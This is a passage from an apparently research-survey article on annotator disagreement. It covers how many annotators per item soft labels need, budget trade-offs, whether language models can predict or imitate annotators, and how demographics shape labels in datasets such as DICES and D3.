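| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

The KL divergence levels off at about 10 annotators, but the entropy correlation doesn't level off until 20 to 50. Kohli attributes this to KL depending mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few votes estimate well, while entropy depends more on the smaller shares. The same pattern appeared on DICES, a set of chatbot conversations labelled for safety, where three annotators gave 90% of the gain in KL but only 62% of the gain in entropy correlation.

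Even three labels per pair beat the best smoothing, 0.569 to 0.489. Smoothing also had an advantage in this comparison, because its majority labels came from 100 annotators and so weren't free.

Three votes per pair are more useful for training a model than for judging a single pair. The entropy of three votes had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, but a model trained on three votes per pair reached a correlation of 0.569 on pairs it had never seen. Sampling noise partly cancels over 2,000 training pairs, so this model ranked new pairs better than three new annotators probably would have. Ten annotators, however, would have done better than a model trained on ten votes per pair, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.608.

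Adding a fraction of a vote to every label before calculating the shares can make up for some of the missing annotators. For example, if three annotators all choose the same one of three labels, adding a third of a vote to each label changes the shares from 100%, 0% and 0% to 83%, 8% and 8%. This adjustment lowered the KL divergence with ten annotators to 0.137, almost the same as with all 100. The entropy correlation rose from 0.594 to 0.617, which could be due to chance, and remained below the full pool's 0.640 in the same runs.

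Cleaning the labels with Dawid and Skene's model, which treats dissent as error, lost most of the benefit of the extra votes. With 20 annotators per conversation on two versions of DICES, the entropy of the raw votes correlated at 0.79 and 0.86 with the entropy of the full pool's votes. After cleaning, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.30.

Kohli's thresholds are rough. The entropy correlation passed 90% of its gain at 20 annotators in two of the five training runs and at 50 in the other three. Kohli also used all 100 labels on a separate set of pairs to choose the best version of each model, which a developer with ten labels per pair couldn't do. And ChaosNLI consists of contested pairs. Extra labels would add almost nothing for items that everyone agrees on. Still, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found a similar threshold when estimating how far annotators polarize over an item, with only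 marginal improvement beyond 20 annotators.

### More items or more annotators?

Kohli kept the set of items fixed, but a developer with a fixed budget can also spend it on more items instead of more annotators per item. Studies of how to build test sets reach opposite conclusions about which is better.

Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, when labels are noisy, the best way to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers is to buy one label each for as many items as possible. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion for machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They had three professional translators mark the errors in each translated document, then simulated smaller studies by drawing from these annotations. One annotator per document gave more stable rankings of the translation systems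 than two annotators per document for half as many documents.

Both studies measure an average over items, and the variance of an average shows why more items help. With N items and n labels for each, it is

Var = v_items/N + v_labels/(Nn)

where v_items is the variance between items and v_labels the variance between labels of the same item. The budget fixes the total number of labels, Nn, so the second term stays the same however the developer divides them. The first term grows as the number of items falls. If the two variances are equal, ten labels per item instead of one makes the total variance 5.5 times as large.

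The advice changes when the goal is to match the annotators' label distribution. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated annotators and two models based on real datasets of offensive comments. One model drew its answers from the annotators' own distribution and the other from a slightly distorted version. Spending a fixed budget on as many as 100 labels per item helped tell the models apart by mean absolute error, which compares average answers item by item. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 annotators per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the simulation to categorical labels. For every dataset, at least one measure could separate the models with 1,000 labels or fewer in total, almost always with more than ten labels per item and therefore fewer than 100 items.

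Some measures need several labels per item to tell a good model from a bad one. Suppose the pool splits evenly on every item, and one model correctly predicts 50/50 while another always gives label A 100%. With one annotator per item, the votes are always 100/0 or 0/100. The first model's total variation distance from them is always 0.5. The second model's distance is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so it also averages 0.5, and adding more items won't separate the two models. With three annotators per item, the first model's average falls to 0.25, and with the whole pool it falls to 0, while the second model's stays at 0.5.

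The Brier score doesn't have this problem. With one annotator per item, it averages 0.5 for the first model and 1 for the second. For both the Brier score and cross-entropy, using single labels instead of the pool's shares adds the same amount to every model's average score. So a developer who can afford only one label per item can still find out which model predicts the pool better, but not which items people dispute.

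In Homan and colleagues' simulations, the best balance between items and labels per item also depended on the measure. When they scored models only by the number of items on which each came closer to the annotators, more items with fewer labels each worked better. Extra labels help less with this measure because a small change in an item's average answer often doesn't change which model is closer.

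These simulations may overstate how many annotators a developer needs. Raising the number of labels per item also raised the number of answers drawn from each model, so part of the benefit came from measuring the models more precisely. A classifier that outputs probabilities doesn't need repeated draws. The translation study could only compare one annotator with two, and its annotators were experts. Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not suit non-experts.

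Kohli notes that the best split between more items and more labels per item is an open question for training. Single labels give the right training target on average, so there is no general reason to prefer ten labels on each of 1,000 items to one label on each of 10,000.

### The same people on many items

All these calculations treat the labels for different items as independent, but one annotator usually labels many items, and a strict annotator is strict on most of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, May 2026) accounts for this by resampling whole annotators along with all their labels. The table shows the smallest total budget that could separate two simulated models by mean absolute error, and the number of labels per item that worked best at that budget. The worse model had 30% of its answers randomly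 altered.

| Dataset | Annotators tracked across items? | Total labels | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | No | 1,000 | 40 |
| DICES | Yes | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxicity | No | 500 | 9 |
| Toxicity | Yes | 1,000 | 20 |

Tracking raised the best number of labels per item in both datasets, but the figures are approximate because the researchers tested numbers above 20 only in steps of 20, up to 100. For accuracy on the Toxicity dataset, however, one label per item remained best, and the total budget rose from 500 to 2,500 instead.

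The reason is that annotators' habits add a third term to the variance, roughly v_annotators/A, where A is the number of different people. Having the same people label more items doesn't reduce this term. If three annotators label 10,000 items each, A is still 3. In DICES every annotator labelled every conversation, so the only way to include more people was to collect more labels per item. A developer who can give different items to different people can raise A without collecting more labels per item.

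### Cheaper ways to collect

Asking each annotator for more information can reduce the number of annotators needed. Collins and colleagues asked about six people per image for the most likely label and its probability, optionally a second label with its own probability, and any labels that were definitely wrong. In 2022 they compared image networks trained on these answers with networks trained on the roughly 51 votes per image in CIFAR-10H. Only 900 training images had either kind of soft label. When the networks trained on one person's answer at a time, the loss on other CIFAR-10H images was 1.281 with six people's probabilities and 1.293 with 51 people's votes, a difference well within the margin of error.

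Using fewer people didn't save time. Giving probabilities took a median of 32 seconds, against 1.8 seconds for a single choice, so six people giving probabilities spent 192 seconds on each image, while 51 people making a single choice spent about 92. Asking for just the most likely label and its probability raised the loss only to 1.320 and would take six people an estimated 77 seconds. That estimate assumes that each of the five parts of the full question takes equally long, which Collins and colleagues didn't measure.

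Asking annotators for probabilities makes most sense when annotators are scarce, for example when the task needs doctors. With only one or two people per image, networks trained on probabilities were more robust to deliberately altered images than networks trained on single choices. But with six annotators instead of 51, each person has more influence on the soft label, so an unusual group can distort it more.

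Another way to save money is to buy extra labels only where they seem necessary. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes two versions. In the first, the developer keeps collecting labels for an item until the estimated confidence in the combined label passes a threshold or the item reaches a maximum number of labels. In the second, every item gets one label, and each further label goes to whichever item is currently most uncertain. Both are sensible ways to find a single label for each item, but they can bias a soft label.

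Suppose a developer has 10,000 items. The pool is unanimous on 8,000 of them and splits 80/20 on the other 2,000. The developer buys three labels for every item, then 17 more for each item where the three disagree. Three annotators will agree on 52% of the 80/20 items, so only about 960 of those items get extra labels. The total is about 46,000 labels, compared with 200,000 for buying 20 labels for every item, but 1,040 of the disputed items look unanimous in the dataset.

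The items that do get extra labels have the opposite bias. The developer chose them because their first three votes were split, so the minority label averages 40% of those votes. Adding 17 ordinary votes lowers its average share to 23%, still above the true 20%. Across all 2,000 disputed items, including those that stopped at three votes, the minority label's recorded share averages only 12%.

The developer can fix part of this by discarding the first three votes for the items that got extra labels, because the remaining 17 give the right share on average. The developer can also buy 17 more labels for each item in a random sample of those whose first three votes agreed, to estimate how much disagreement the first round missed. A sample of 500 items would add 8,500 labels and still leave the total far below 200,000.

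### A worked budget

Collins and colleagues paid annotators $8 an hour, with a bonus that could raise it to $9. At the base rate, a choice that takes 1.8 seconds costs 0.4 cents, and a set of probabilities that takes 32 seconds costs 7.1 cents. The table gives the cost of labelling 10,000 images.

| Labels per image | Single choices | Cost | Probabilities | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | $40 | 89 hours | $711 |
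| 5 | 25 hours | $200 | 444 hours | $3,556 |
| 20 | 100 hours | $800 | 1,778 hours | $14,222 |

At the $9 rate, every figure is an eighth higher. The table leaves out platform fees, training, and pay for people whose labels the developer later rejects. Sorting small photographs is also unusually quick. If annotators need half a minute to read a text and choose a label, collecting single choices costs about as much as the table lists for collecting probabilities.

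At these prices, meeting Kohli's thresholds for 10,000 texts at 32 seconds per label would cost about $7,100 with ten annotators per item, or $14,200 to $35,600 with 20 to 50. Ten are enough for a developer who only needs predictions close to the label distribution on average. A developer who wants the model to pick out disputed items has a reason to pay for more annotators per item or to label fewer items, since the same $7,100 would pay for 20 labels on each of 5,000 texts.

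A balanced pool costs even more. Suppose a developer wants 20 labels per image from a group that makes up 10% of a platform's workers. Random recruitment would require about 200 labels per image, or $8,000 for the 10,000 images even at 1.8 seconds per label. Collecting 20 labels per image from the group and 20 from everyone else reduces this to $1,600, but the group then has to supply 200,000 labels. If each person labels 200 images, as in CIFAR-10H, the developer has to find 1,000 people from the group.

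Some projects have recruited on that scale. The D3code dataset has 4,554 items labelled for offensiveness by 4,309 annotators from 21 countries, balanced by gender and age. A smaller project may not find enough people from a rare group at the standard rate. It can pay more, wait longer, or let each person label more items, but the last option makes the labels depend on fewer people's habits.

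## Can AI models replace or assist the annotators?

A developer who can't afford 20 annotators per item, or can't find enough people from a small group, may use a large language model instead. The model can predict how annotators would split on an item, imitate annotators of a particular background, or suggest labels for people to check. Some hired annotators also use these models without telling the developer.

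### One good label isn't a distribution

Language models can often replace an annotator when the developer only wants one label per item. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test estimates the probability that the model's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen annotator's, for example because it is closer to the majority. The paper tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The most successful were closed models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so current models would probably do better.

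A model can be better than an annotator in this sense and still erase the disagreement. Suppose 60% of the pool would choose the majority label on every item. A model that always gives that label matches the majority on every item, while a randomly chosen annotator matches it 60% of the time. If the model labelled the dataset, the entropy of each item's labels would be zero instead of 0.97 bits. For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified test that accounts for minority opinions.

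Using several models restores some disagreement, which tends to appear on items that are hard to label. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), three models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) labelled 825 utterances that experts had also labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less accurate their majority vote was. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that the average agreement of 13 models with a human annotator falls from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Much of that fall is unavoidable, because a single label cannot match every annotator when the annotators disagree with each other.

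Disagreement among models doesn't show how much people would disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of items in a safety dataset, and it cites earlier work in which models disagreed less than people on such tasks. If two of three models label a text unsafe, it doesn't follow that two-thirds of any group of people would.

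### Predicting the split

A developer can instead ask one model for the whole distribution of votes. In August 2026, Lail had gpt-5.6-terra, the model from the dice experiment, predict how the 100 annotators had voted on each ChaosNLI pair. Its predictions differed from the real shares by an average Manhattan distance of 0.458. Two random halves of the annotators differ by only 0.158, so the model's error was about three times what sampling alone would produce. The model's stated confidence averaged 90.3 out of 100 and barely correlated with its error (−0.13).

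A few human labels would estimate the annotators' split about as well as the model does. If the pool splits 62/25/13 over three labels, the shares among five random annotators differ from the pool's by 0.46 on average, summed over the labels. Letting the model reason at length may not help. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, describes the results as mixed and cites a finding that long reasoning mostly determines the final answer instead of improving the predicted distribution.

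A prediction worth a few votes is still useful if the developer knows when to trust it. Lail treats it as a number of extra votes, called the trust, λ. If n annotators have labelled the item and cₖ of them chose label k, the combined estimate of that label's share is

mₖ = (λqₖ + cₖ) / (λ + n)

where qₖ is the share that the model predicted. A small regression sets λ for each item by checking the model's predictions against labels already collected. Its clues include how closely the item resembles labelled ones and how much the prediction changes when the prompt is reworded.

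The total λ + n separates uncertainty due to limited evidence (the epistemic part) from disagreement in the annotator pool. Suppose the model predicts an even split between two labels on two items, with a trust of λ = 5 on each. Nobody has labelled the first item, while ten annotators have split five to five on the second. The combined estimate is 50/50 for both, so both have a total uncertainty of one bit. But the first item has only five votes' worth of evidence and the second has 15, so the epistemic part is 0.13 bits for the first and 0.05 bits for the second. The developer would therefore learn more from one more label on the first item.

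The separation worked on the dice, where estimated ignorance had a correlation of 0.66 with the true error and only 0.08 with the true entropy. However, the regression's inputs included how informative each die's description was, which is rarely so clear in real datasets. The model's own confidence did not reliably track the error. It averaged 90.9 with no description and 0.4 with a weak one, although the errors were almost the same (0.53 and 0.54). With a strong description, the error fell to 0.007, but the confidence was only 14.8.

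Lail then used ChaosNLI to test which items a developer should send to people. Each pair started with zero to ten of its human labels, and each selection rule picked 311 pairs, a tenth of the total, for more labelling. The table shows how much the new labels reduced the total Manhattan distance from the annotators' shares across those 311 pairs.

| Pairs chosen for more labels | Error removed |
|---|---|
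| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy in the model's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 6.9 |

Choosing pairs by the model's entropy or confidence was no better than choosing them at random. Total uncertainty may have done even worse because it favours pairs whose labels are already split, which need another label less.

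Labelling the least-labelled pairs first did about as well as the full method because the regression gave nearly every pair the same trust, worth about five votes. The evidence for each pair was then five plus its number of labels, so the ranking by epistemic uncertainty largely followed the label counts. ChaosNLI's short sentence pairs gave the regression little information to use. The full method could do better only on data where the model predicts some kinds of item much better than others, and Lail found no such public dataset with enough labels to check the result. The comparison was also exploratory. A related score, which Lail had chosen in advance for the main test, removed 12.7 and wasn't clearly better than the model's entropy.

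So a prediction from this model can replace the first few votes on an item, but the model's output doesn't reliably show which predictions are wrong. Until a better signal is available, spreading the human labels evenly over the items is a sensible default.

### Imitating a described group

A prompt can also ask the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Black woman in her forties with a college degree. If this worked, a developer could fill gaps in the annotator pool without recruiting anyone. Early results were discouraging, including those in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023).

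In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether training would help a model predict each annotator's label. They combined five datasets with about 147,000 labels from 2,614 people, covering tasks such as rating how offensive or polite a text is, and used them to train Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identifying number, or both.

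For annotators the model had already seen, the demographic description improved predictions on new texts, but the identifying number improved them much more. Using both was little better than using the number alone. For annotators the model had never seen, the description barely improved predictions over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues explain this by showing that the gains came mainly from annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the data. If only one annotator is an Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies only him, and the model can learn his habits without learning anything about older Asian men. Learning individuals' habits did help the model reflect disagreement, but it requires labels from those same individuals.

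Newer models haven't solved the problem. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 versions of open models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness and politeness on a five-point scale. A score based on the Wasserstein distance measured how closely the predicted distributions matched those of real annotator groups, from 0 for opposite ends of the scale to 1 for a perfect match.

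Without any description, the models matched White and college-educated annotators most closely. For models without instruction tuning (training that teaches a model to follow requests), the average score was 0.089 higher for White annotators than for Black annotators. That gap is equivalent to placing more than a third of the probability one point further off on the scale. The gap was 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, and the scores for men and women were almost the same.

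Adding a description moved the predictions towards majority groups and away from the minority groups it was supposed to represent. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, where descriptions with two attributes made it worse. It appeared only in the instruction-tuned models, including the larger ones. An average over all groups hides the effect because the gains and losses nearly cancel.

Describing the annotator to a model can go wrong, as it did for one Reddit comment that swears while attacking laws about women's bodies. Of four women, two rated the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose very offensive. Without a description, Llama 3.1 70B put 92% of its probability on the third and fourth points of the scale. When told to answer as a woman, it put 84% on "not offensive at all". The score barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.67, because the model first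 overestimated how offensive the women found the comment and then underestimated it. It did not predict their disagreement in either case.

Four women are too few to establish what women think of the comment, and samples are this small throughout the study. Each text had about six annotators, so a small group often had only one or two. When a group has one annotator, the prediction with the best expected score puts all its probability on the group's median answer, even if the group is deeply divided. The scores therefore can't show whether the models capture disagreement within a group. The shift away from minority groups is better supported, because Occhipinti and colleagues checked comparisons between groups with a second measure that ignores how spread out a prediction is.

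More detailed descriptions may not produce more variety either. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* gave models the writing and doctoral dissertations of individual experts and asked them to imitate those experts. The labels varied relatively little between imitations and much more between models from different providers.

If a demographic group is missing from the annotator pool, a developer can always prompt a model to produce a label distribution for it. But the developer can't tell whether that distribution resembles the group's real one without collecting labels from the group, which is the expense the prompt was meant to avoid.

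### Suggesting labels for people to check

AI suggestions can influence annotators' answers, even though assisting annotators seems safer than replacing them. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) had 18 volunteers mark events in surveillance-style videos. Each volunteer labelled five videos from scratch and five with suggestions from a system based on CLIP, an image-and-text model from 2021. The system suggested each event's start and end times, its type and whether it was normal.

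Suggestions cut the average labelling time by 23%. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed more closely about when events started and ended, but the entropy of the event labels barely changed, from 1.18 to 1.17. The entropy of the choice between normal and abnormal fell from 0.64 to 0.60. Annotators accepted only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged and relabelled half, but deleted none.

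The steady entropy is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gutiérrez and colleagues calculated it over all the time slices of a video together. If every annotator labelled the first half of a video "walking" and the second half "fighting", the entropy would be one bit, although nobody disagreed. Some of the 1.18 must therefore reflect how much happens in the videos, and real disagreement could have fallen by more than the total suggests. Gutiérrez and colleagues also warn that the study was too small to rule out subtle effects.

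A larger project, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), found clear evidence that annotators lean towards a suggestion. It collected at least 11 labels for each object in four well-known image datasets. Annotators saw a box around the object and a proposed class, which they could accept or replace with another class or "can't solve". The proposals came from earlier annotators, not from a model. For a small set of objects, the project also collected labels without a proposal. The table shows how many percentage points the proposal added to the proposed class's share of the votes, before and after a statistical correction.

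| Images | Added share | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen objects | +16.8 | +7.2 |
| Pascal VOC | +7.0 | +3.2 |
| Cityscapes | +6.1 | +5.5 |
| COCO, animals | +4.5 | +3.5 |
| KITTI | −1.8 | −1.5 |

A 16.8-point shift toward the proposed label can badly distort a soft label. If 60% of annotators would call an object a bowl and 40% a cup, proposing "bowl" changes the split to about 77/23 and lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.78 bits. Proposing "cup" changes the split to 43/57, which leaves the entropy almost the same but makes the majority label wrong.

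The correction removed more than half of the lean for kitchen objects, but it brought their label distributions only 9% closer to those collected without proposals. Some of the remaining distance is sampling noise, and some remains because removing the average lean doesn't recover what each object's annotators would have chosen on their own. More annotators wouldn't fix the second problem, since they would all see the same proposal.

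Model suggestions save annotators time on tasks such as drawing boxes or marking when an event starts. They are a poor way to collect disagreement about the labels themselves, unless the developer also labels a sample without suggestions to measure how far they sway annotators. Lail's formula avoids this influence by combining the model's prediction with the annotators' votes afterwards, so annotators never need to see the prediction.

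### Annotators who use AI without saying so

A developer who pays for human labels may get a model's answers instead. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors improving OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. Some projects employ contractors to rate ChatGPT's responses, and the workforce across projects numbered more than ten thousand, according to an internal document. One contractor told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, said that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

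Nobody knows how often annotators use AI to produce labels. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had paid online workers for written answers said they had noticed AI-generated ones. The most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast work. A label chosen with a click has no writing style, so AI use is probably harder to detect in labels than in text.

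Annotators who copy a model's answers distort the label distribution. Suppose the pool would split 60/40 between A and B, but 30% of annotators copy the answer of the same model. If the model answers A, the recorded split is 72/28, and the entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.86 bits. If it answers B, the split becomes 42/58 and the majority label changes. Twenty labels then contain about 14 people's judgements and one model's answer counted six times. Collecting more labels makes the wrong shares look more precise. Annotators who click carelessly instead pull the votes towards an even split, because their answers are random. One contractor Cox interviewed admitted to sometimes choosing at random, or choosing the worst response on purpose.

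When annotators copy their answers from the same AI model, statistical cleaning can make the labels worse. Dawid and Skene's method can mistake the copiers for the most reliable annotators because they agree with one another almost perfectly. A developer could instead look for annotators who match a popular model unusually often on disputed items, but this would also cast suspicion on honest annotators who judge as the model does. In tests by Occhipinti and colleagues, the models' judgments were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators.

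## How much do annotators' demographics shape their disagreement?

Changing the mix of annotators in a pool changes its label distribution only if the new annotators label differently. Developers usually describe the mix by age, gender, ethnicity and country, because annotators can report these on a short form. Researchers disagree about how much these attributes matter, partly because they ask two different questions: whether groups label differently on average, and how well a person's group predicts that person's label.

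### DICES

In most datasets, few people label each item and different groups see different items, which makes groups hard to compare. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by having 123 US annotators judge the same 350 conversations, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each annotator answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made the overall label "unsafe".

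The researchers dropped 19 annotators for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 104, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine (Latino or Latina), 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Just over 60% of their labels were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Which ethnic group agreed most depends on the measure. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) report Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Fleiss' kappa, is 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.215 among Latine annotators, 0.193 among Black annotators, 0.153 among multiracial annotators, and 0.145 among White annotators and among Asian annotators. But when Aroyo and colleagues measured agreement by entropy, or by the share of annotators who chose the most popular label, White annotators agreed significantly more than the others and multiracial annotators significantly less.

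The measures conflict because alpha discounts agreement that comes from giving one label most of the time. If everyone in a group answered "safe" at random 90% of the time, two members would agree on 82% of conversations, yet alpha would be zero. This probably matters here because White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with less than two to one in the whole pool.

Each conversation also had a label from a trust-and-safety expert, which five other experts checked. The expert's label differed from the annotators' majority label on 34% of conversations. In 30% only the expert chose "unsafe", and in 4% only the majority did. This gap is too one-sided to be explained by random errors, though that doesn't settle whether the experts' labels should prevail.

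Some of the disagreement in DICES has little to do with annotators' backgrounds. In 2026, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* fitted simple rules to each annotator's labels. Some annotators marked conversations unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the instructions left open. The analysis included the 19 annotators who failed the quality checks, so it may overstate how common it is to misread the task.

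The same method also showed differences between groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot responded warmly, then moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

### Testing groups with GRASP

GRASP is a method for checking whether a group shares a perspective that sets it apart. It first measures agreement among the group's members, here with alpha. It then measures agreement between members and everyone else, using a version of alpha that only compares pairs with one person from each side. The result is the ratio of the two:

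ratio = agreement within the group / agreement with everyone else

In DICES, White men's agreement with one another is 0.218 and their agreement with outsiders is 0.173, a ratio of 1.26. A ratio of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with one another. A ratio below 1 means that they agree more with outsiders, which suggests that the group combines people with different views. High agreement within a group doesn't by itself show that its members share a distinct view, because agreement would also be high on an easy task where everyone agrees.

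To test whether a ratio could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffled the demographic records among the annotators but left the labels in place, so the nine "White men" could be any nine people in the pool. They did this many times, recalculated the ratio each time, and counted how often it was more extreme than the real one. Because each person's 350 labels stay together, the test doesn't treat them as independent.

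Testing many groups produces false alarms, so the researchers also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits their expected share among the results counted as significant. The table shows results from DICES and from D3, the 21-country dataset of offensiveness labels. Every ratio in the table except the one for women in D3 was significant before correction.

| Dataset | Group | Within group | With others | Ratio | Significant after correction? |
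|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | Yes |
| DICES | Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 | No |
| DICES | All Latine annotators | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 | No |
| DICES | Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 | No |
| DICES | White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 | No |
| DICES | Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | No |
| D3 | Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 | Yes |
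| D3 | North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 | Yes |
| D3 | Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 | Yes |
| D3 | Arab countries | 0.133 | 0.113 | 1.17 | No |
| D3 | Aged 18 to 30 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 1.07 | Yes |
| D3 | Aged 30 to 50 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.85 | Yes |
| D3 | Women | 0.110 | 0.108 | 1.02 | No |

The DICES evidence is thin. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested 20 groups on three measures each, and 17 of the 60 results were significant before correction. Chance would produce about six, because the test counts both unusually high and unusually low values and allows 5% for each. Some of the differences are therefore probably real, although the groups overlap, which makes the 17 hard to interpret. Only two results remained significant after correction: the ratio for White men, of whom there were nine, and Latine women's unusually high agreement with everyone else. Age and gender made no significant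 difference by themselves.

Far more results stayed significant after correction on D3. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each D3 comment from 1 to 5, and the analysis counted scores of 3 or more as offensive. Annotators from Latin America and Oceania resembled those from the Arab countries, with ratios of about 1.15 that were no longer significant after correction. Annotators from the Indian and Chinese cultural regions agreed with one another about as much as with outsiders, but the ratio was 2.2 among people over 50 in the Chinese region. It was 2.17 among the 41 people who described their gender as neither man nor woman. That last result is significant after correction according to the paper's text, but not according to its table.

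The datasets differ partly because of their size. D3 has 4,309 annotators, enough to confirm a ratio as close to 1 as 1.07, while DICES can't confirm a ratio of 0.54 for nine Asian women. The ratios also don't show how low agreement is overall. Agreement between two North Americans is only slightly above chance (0.143), and agreement between a North American and someone from another region is a little lower (0.110). Region matters, but most of the disagreement is between people from the same region.

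### Do groups give different labels on average?

GRASP measures agreement, so it can't show whether one group is stricter than another. To study that, Pei and Jurgens (*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, 2023) collected POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 labels and texts from 1,484 US annotators who matched the national population in sex, age and ethnicity. They compared groups on three tasks, allowing for differences between items.

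When 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were from 1 to 5, Black annotators gave ratings 0.29 points higher than White annotators on average. People aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 points higher than those under 25. Men and women didn't differ significantly. When annotators rated how polite emails were, people in their late forties and early fifties gave ratings about 0.30 points higher than the youngest group, and people with college degrees gave ratings 0.15 points lower than those who had only finished high school. Women rated emails 0.04 points lower than men.

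In the third task, annotators answered questions about a passage by highlighting text. Those with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those with only a high school education, and scores also differed by ethnicity and age. Pei and Jurgens connect these gaps to unequal education and economic opportunity. Unlike the differences in offensiveness ratings, these gaps reflect how well people did the task, so a developer has less reason to preserve them in a soft label.

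The analysis overstates how certain these differences are because it accounts for the comment but not for the annotator. Each person rated about 50 comments, and the model treats those ratings as independent. If people's general strictness explained a tenth of the variance left after accounting for the comment, the standard errors should be about 2.4 times as large. The estimate for Black annotators relative to Asian annotators would then be 1.7 standard errors from zero instead of 4.1, and no longer significant.

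Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, added a term for each annotator's general strictness and found no clear difference in average offensiveness ratings between demographic groups. They got the same result on a hate speech dataset with 1,385 annotators. But they tested a very large number of possible effects with a method that pulls small ones towards zero, so they could have missed a real difference of 0.3 points.

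The differences that remained depended on the comment or on a combination of attributes. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In the hate speech data, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones if they were conservative and higher ratings if they were liberal. Such effects can cancel out, so a group may have the same average rating as everyone else and still differ on particular items.

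Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that annotators' beliefs matter as well as their identity. Their study had 641 people rate 15 posts, and 173 people rate about 600 posts, each of which received six labels, according to *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023). Maurer and colleagues report that more conservative annotators rated anti-Black posts as less toxic than other annotators did, and posts in African American English as more toxic. Demographics were also more strongly associated with labels on anti-Black posts than with labels on vulgar posts or posts in African American English.

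Homan and colleagues describe a DICES conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 23 Black annotators, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. The researchers suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

Such clear differences disappear across many conversations. Homan and colleagues combined DICES with 990 similar conversations, which together had 252 annotators from the United States and India. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect by itself once their model held the other attributes constant, but certain combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White men or women to give a label other than "safe", while East Asian women had 53.5% lower odds than White men of calling a conversation unsafe.

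Including these combinations improved the model's predictions, but some groups were tiny, with 10 Indigenous and 11 multiracial annotators. The result for age is unusable as reported, because older annotators gave fewer "safe" labels according to the text but fewer "unsafe" ones according to a chart caption.

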